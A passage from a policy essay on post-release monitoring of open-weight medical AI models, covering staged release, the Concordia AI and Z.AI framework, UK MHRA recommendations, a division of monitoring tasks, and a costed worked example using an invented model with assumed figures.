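People who would restrict release can point to the invented advisory, after which users corrected only about 11% of the copies. A company that hosts its model can correct it for everyone in a day. A developer can release a model's weights later but can't recall them once they are out, so it makes sense to wait when there is little evidence.

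The objection is that hosting gives up the main benefits of open models. A clinic without a reliable internet connection can't use a hosted model, and some hospitals aren't allowed to send patient data to an outside company. Restricting only medical models might also make care worse. General models are just as easy to download, and a doctor who can't get MedGemma 2 may use the general Gemma model, which does somewhat worse on medical tasks.

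The restriction can be temporary. A releaser could let twenty hospitals use a new model for six months, with full logs, before publishing the weights. Clinicians would review a few thousand of the logged answers for dangerous mistakes. The trial wouldn't reveal errors that compression adds later, and clinics elsewhere would have to wait for the model. For a model that will run on millions of phones, a delay of a few months seems reasonable. Permanent restriction is much harder to justify while comparable general models are free.

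### The Concordia AI and Z.AI framework

The most detailed plan for managing open weights comes from Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases open models. Tse and colleagues published it in November 2026. It covers frontier general-purpose models, those whose abilities in risky areas approach or match the best available. Its limits on acceptable risk address dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, so they wouldn't stop the release of a model that recommends the wrong dose of enoxaparin.

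Tse and colleagues call monitoring after release "methodologically underdeveloped" because, once people have downloaded the weights, the developer has no central point from which to see how they use, change or pass on the model. Watermarks and fingerprints help only somewhat. The framework therefore proposes three indirect methods:

- watching how people misuse similar hosted models, and inferring what they might do with downloaded ones;
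- technical monitoring of the derivatives that people publish on hubs;
- sharing early warnings and responses to incidents among developers and others.

The first method could work better in medicine than in security. An attacker may avoid a hosted service because the company is watching, but doctors have no such reason to ask a hosted model different questions than they would ask a downloaded one. Ant runs its flagship LingSante model inside Afu, which handles nearly 20 million consultations a day. If the model gave a particular wrong dose once in 100,000 consultations, and Afu used it for all of them, Ant could find about 200 examples a day. Clinics that run the downloaded file would benefit if Ant looked for such errors and published what it found. They would still have to watch for errors caused by compression or by their own fine-tuning.

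Tse and colleagues sort models into green, yellow and red zones for release. Developers can publish a green model's weights in full, but should stage or restrict a yellow model's release and suspend a red model's. Options between full release and suspension include access for vetted researchers and downloads for approved users. Z.AI staged the release of its GLM-5.3 model. Vetted security partners tested it first, then other users got access through Z.AI's service, and the company published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

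Even after releasing a green model, the developer should document it and monitor its effects through whatever feedback channels exist. Tse and colleagues also want developers to retest the affected parts of a model after any material change in its training data, tool use or release method. A medical version of that rule should also require retesting after compression. If a model turns out to be too dangerous after release, hubs, app makers and users have to respond.

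Tse and colleagues see hubs and the organisations that deploy models as the main places where control remains possible, including through identity checks on users. For most medical models, the benefit of identity checks wouldn't justify the intrusion. They don't establish whether the model gives the right dose, and users can still pass the file on. Asking users for an email address, so that they can be sent warnings, would provide most of the benefit and intrude much less.

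For models well below the frontier, the framework recommends only simplified evaluation and self-governance by the community and industry. This protects small releasers, but capability is the wrong test for medical models, for the same reason that training compute is. Duties for medical models should depend on how many patients a model is likely to affect and what it does for them.

### What health bodies have proposed

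WHO's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence for Health* still lists its January 2024 guidance on large multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. The UN Innovation Network's *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence for Health* recommends that governments require independent audits after release when organisations use such a model on a large scale. The auditors should publish their results and break them down by users' age, race or disability, which could reveal that a model works badly for one group. With open weights, it is hard to decide when use has become "large scale", because nobody has figures on use. A regulator could order an audit once a certain number of hospitals had registered the model, or once a derivative had become popular on a hub.

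Many governments aren't ready to do this. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *WHO warns Europe's AI health governance gap is becoming irreversible* that nearly two-thirds of countries in WHO's European Region use AI for diagnosis, but only one in 12 has a strategy for governing it. A November 2026 WHO policy brief deals with compensation. According to its abstract, in Latest Health News' *Artificial intelligence and liability in health systems across the WHO European region* (2026), patients may struggle to prove fault and cause, and uncertainty over who is responsible could leave gaps in accountability. These problems are worse when the patient doesn't know which model was used.

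The United Kingdom has gone furthest towards a national plan. In September 2025 the MHRA set up an independent commission on AI in healthcare, which published 44 recommendations a year later. The government accepted all of them on 6 October 2026, according to MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026). Several bear directly on monitoring:

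| Recommendation | How well it fits open weights |
|---|---|
| Mechanisms to identify AI devices in use, with version control | Well, if the version includes the file hash |
| A public search of safety information, including incidents | Well, if it also covers models that aren't devices |
| Improvements to the Yellow Card scheme | Well, because doctors and patients can report without a manufacturer |
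| Staged authorisation, like a learner driver's plates | For app makers, but nobody applies on behalf of a bare file |
| Contracts that divide responsibilities between maker and hospital | Poorly, because a free download has no seller to negotiate with |
| Fines for manufacturers that break the rules | Poorly, unless the model has a manufacturer |

The wording on versions comes from Robinson's *MHRA Sets Out 44 AI Recommendations for UK Healthcare* (2026). The search and the staged authorisation appear in the official summary, *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026). The other three appear in HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*. The commission hopes that clearer contracts will keep frontline staff from being "left carrying the full weight of post-deployment responsibilities", which could happen in a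 hospital that downloads its own model.

The commissioners discussed some of these gaps at their third meeting, including whether healthcare providers are able to monitor AI and how to oversee AI that companies offer directly to the public, according to minutes from the National AI Commission. The MHRA has also opened applications for a new phase of AI Airlock, its programme for testing ways to regulate AI, according to the Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026). This phase focuses on surveillance after devices reach patients. A hospital that runs an open model on its own server would be a useful test case, because its staff would have to do the work that the MHRA normally expects of a manufacturer.

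American hospital bodies rely more on voluntary action. The 2025 guidance from the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI asks hospitals to report confidentially and to keep checking the quality of their AI tools. For open models, the confidential reports also need to reach the releaser. To keep hospitals protected, a patient safety organisation could remove the names of the patient and the hospital before sending the releaser the rest of the report, including the question, the answer and the file hash.

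### Who could do each task

None of these parties can do the whole job, so the table divides it into six tasks. The effort estimates are rough. The last column uses the four cases from the beginning: a hospital, an app maker, a doctor alone and a patient alone.

| Task | Who can do it | New law? | Rough effort | Cases it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contact point | The releaser, with the hub as a fallback | No, but guidance should protect releasers from becoming manufacturers | A day to set up, then a few hours a week for a popular model | All four, if the user knows the model's name |
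| Version list | The releaser for its own files, the hub for public derivatives | No | A day per release, plus a few months of programming at the hub | All four, except for private derivatives |
| Advisory feed | A hub, a nonprofit or a public body | No | One or two staff, plus changes to chat programs | Hospitals and app makers that subscribe; doctors and patients whose chat program checks it |
| Report intake | A medicines or device regulator | Not for voluntary reports; yes to make reports compulsory for models that aren't devices | Two to four staff for a small national service | All four, but few reports will come from patients |
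| Re-testing | A university or public laboratory | No, but it needs funding | Three to five staff for a handful of models | All four, for the public files it tests |
| Hospital register of models in use | Each hospital | No to start; yes to make it compulsory | About a week of staff time a year | Hospitals, and doctors who declare what they use at work |

The version list should come first because the advisory feed and the hospital register both depend on it. Most of the hashes are already public, but there is no reliable record of which file came from which. A contact point is the easiest part of the arrangement to set up, and any releaser could add one to a model card today.

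When doctors and patients use these models on their own, monitoring depends mostly on their chat programs. Besides showing warnings, these programs could add a "report this answer" button without any change in the law. The button should show users exactly what it will send, and send nothing until they agree. Regulators cannot easily require this of a free program whose maker is abroad, so it depends on the maker's goodwill or on pressure from users.

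The most important use of a new law would be to require participation, because hospitals that volunteer for a register probably already look after their models well. A regulator could begin with volunteers and require registration once it knew how much work was involved.

### One year for a single popular model

This example uses ExampleMed 4B, the invented model from the sample advisory. It assumes that all six tasks are running, and every figure in it is also an assumption. The model and its derivatives give 6 million answers about patients in a year, and one answer in 10,000 contributes to serious harm. Somebody recognises the model's part in a fifth of the harms in hospitals, a tenth of those involving apps or doctors alone, and a thirtieth of those involving patients alone. One in five of the people who recognise it files a report.

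| Who runs the model | Answers | Serious harms | Harms that someone links to the model | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 2,000,000 | 200 | 40 | 8 |
| App makers | 2,000,000 | 200 | 20 | 4 |
| Doctors alone | 500,000 | 50 | 5 | 1 |
| Patients alone | 1,500,000 | 150 | 5 | 1 |
| All | 6,000,000 | 600 | 70 | 14 |

A reporting rate of one in five is optimistic. At the 6% typical of medicines, the 14 reports would fall to about four.

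Serious harm makes up only a small part of what arrives. Assume 400 reports in total, of which 136 describe errors that someone caught in time and 250 are duplicates, general complaints or too vague to use. The central work then looks like this:

| Task | Assumption | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Version list and contact point | 5 hours a week | 260 |
| Reading and sorting reports | 400 reports at 1.5 hours each | 600 |
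| Rerunning cases | 50 cases at 12 hours each | 600 |
| Writing test questions | 2,000 questions at 1 hour each | 2,000 |
| Testing files | 25 files at 13 hours each, including a clinician's check of sample answers | 325 |
| Advisories | 6 at 40 hours each | 240 |
| Total | | 4,025 |

The central work takes about 4,000 hours a year, or two and a half full-time jobs at 1,600 hours each. At $100 an hour it costs roughly $400,000, not counting computers. If 150 hospitals run the model and each spends 40 hours a year on its register and on answering enquiries, they add 6,000 hours, more than the central work takes. Each hospital's register would cover its other models too, so the time per model would fall. The test questions could also be reused, so ten similar models would need about 14 central staff instead of 25.

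Suppose that one flaw, a failure to adjust doses for kidney disease, causes 120 of the 600 harms. If people report it as often as other problems, the team would receive about three reports of serious harm in the year and 27 reports of errors caught in time. After four months, it would have one serious case and about nine caught errors. The caught errors make the pattern visible, which is a good reason to accept reports even when nobody was harmed.

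The team publishes an advisory at that point. Assume that it stops 90% of the faulty answers in hospitals, 75% in apps, 20% among doctors alone and 10% among patients alone:

| | Serious harms from the flaw |
|---|---|
| Before the advisory | 40 |
| Prevented by the advisory | 47 |
| After the advisory, from copies still in use | 33 |
| Total without an advisory | 120 |

If the laboratory found the flaw early enough to publish after one month, the advisory would prevent 65 harms instead of 47. This is the main reason to spend half of the central hours on test questions.

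On these figures, preventing one serious harm costs about $8,500 in central staff time, or about $21,000 if hospital staff time is included at the same rate. The arrangement looks like good value, but that depends heavily on the harm rate. If harm is ten times rarer, the cost rises to about $210,000, even assuming the team still finds the flaw after four months, which it probably wouldn't with so few reports. In a year with no correctable flaw, the spending would not prevent any harm.

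### Harms that would still go unseen

In this example, nobody links the model to 530 of the 600 serious harms, and people who make the link in another 56 cases don't report it. Laboratory tests might reveal the flaws behind some of these unreported harms, but the team would never learn who the patients were.

Missed diagnoses would account for many of the unseen harms. If a patient dies of a melanoma that an AI model on their phone had classified as harmless, the family may not know that the patient had consulted it. Asking patients at skin cancer clinics whether they had used AI would uncover only some of these cases.

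This arrangement would also miss problems in private derivatives. If a hospital fine-tunes a model, doesn't share it and doesn't run the laboratory's test kit, the first sign of trouble will probably be harm to a patient. No test of the weights would catch wrong inputs either, as in the SystmOne case.

Small declines in care would be even harder to detect. A doctor who relies on a model for years may become worse at noticing its mistakes, and a model that recommends slightly too many scans may expose thousands of people to unnecessary radiation. Each decision looks reasonable in the patient's notes, so nobody has anything to report.
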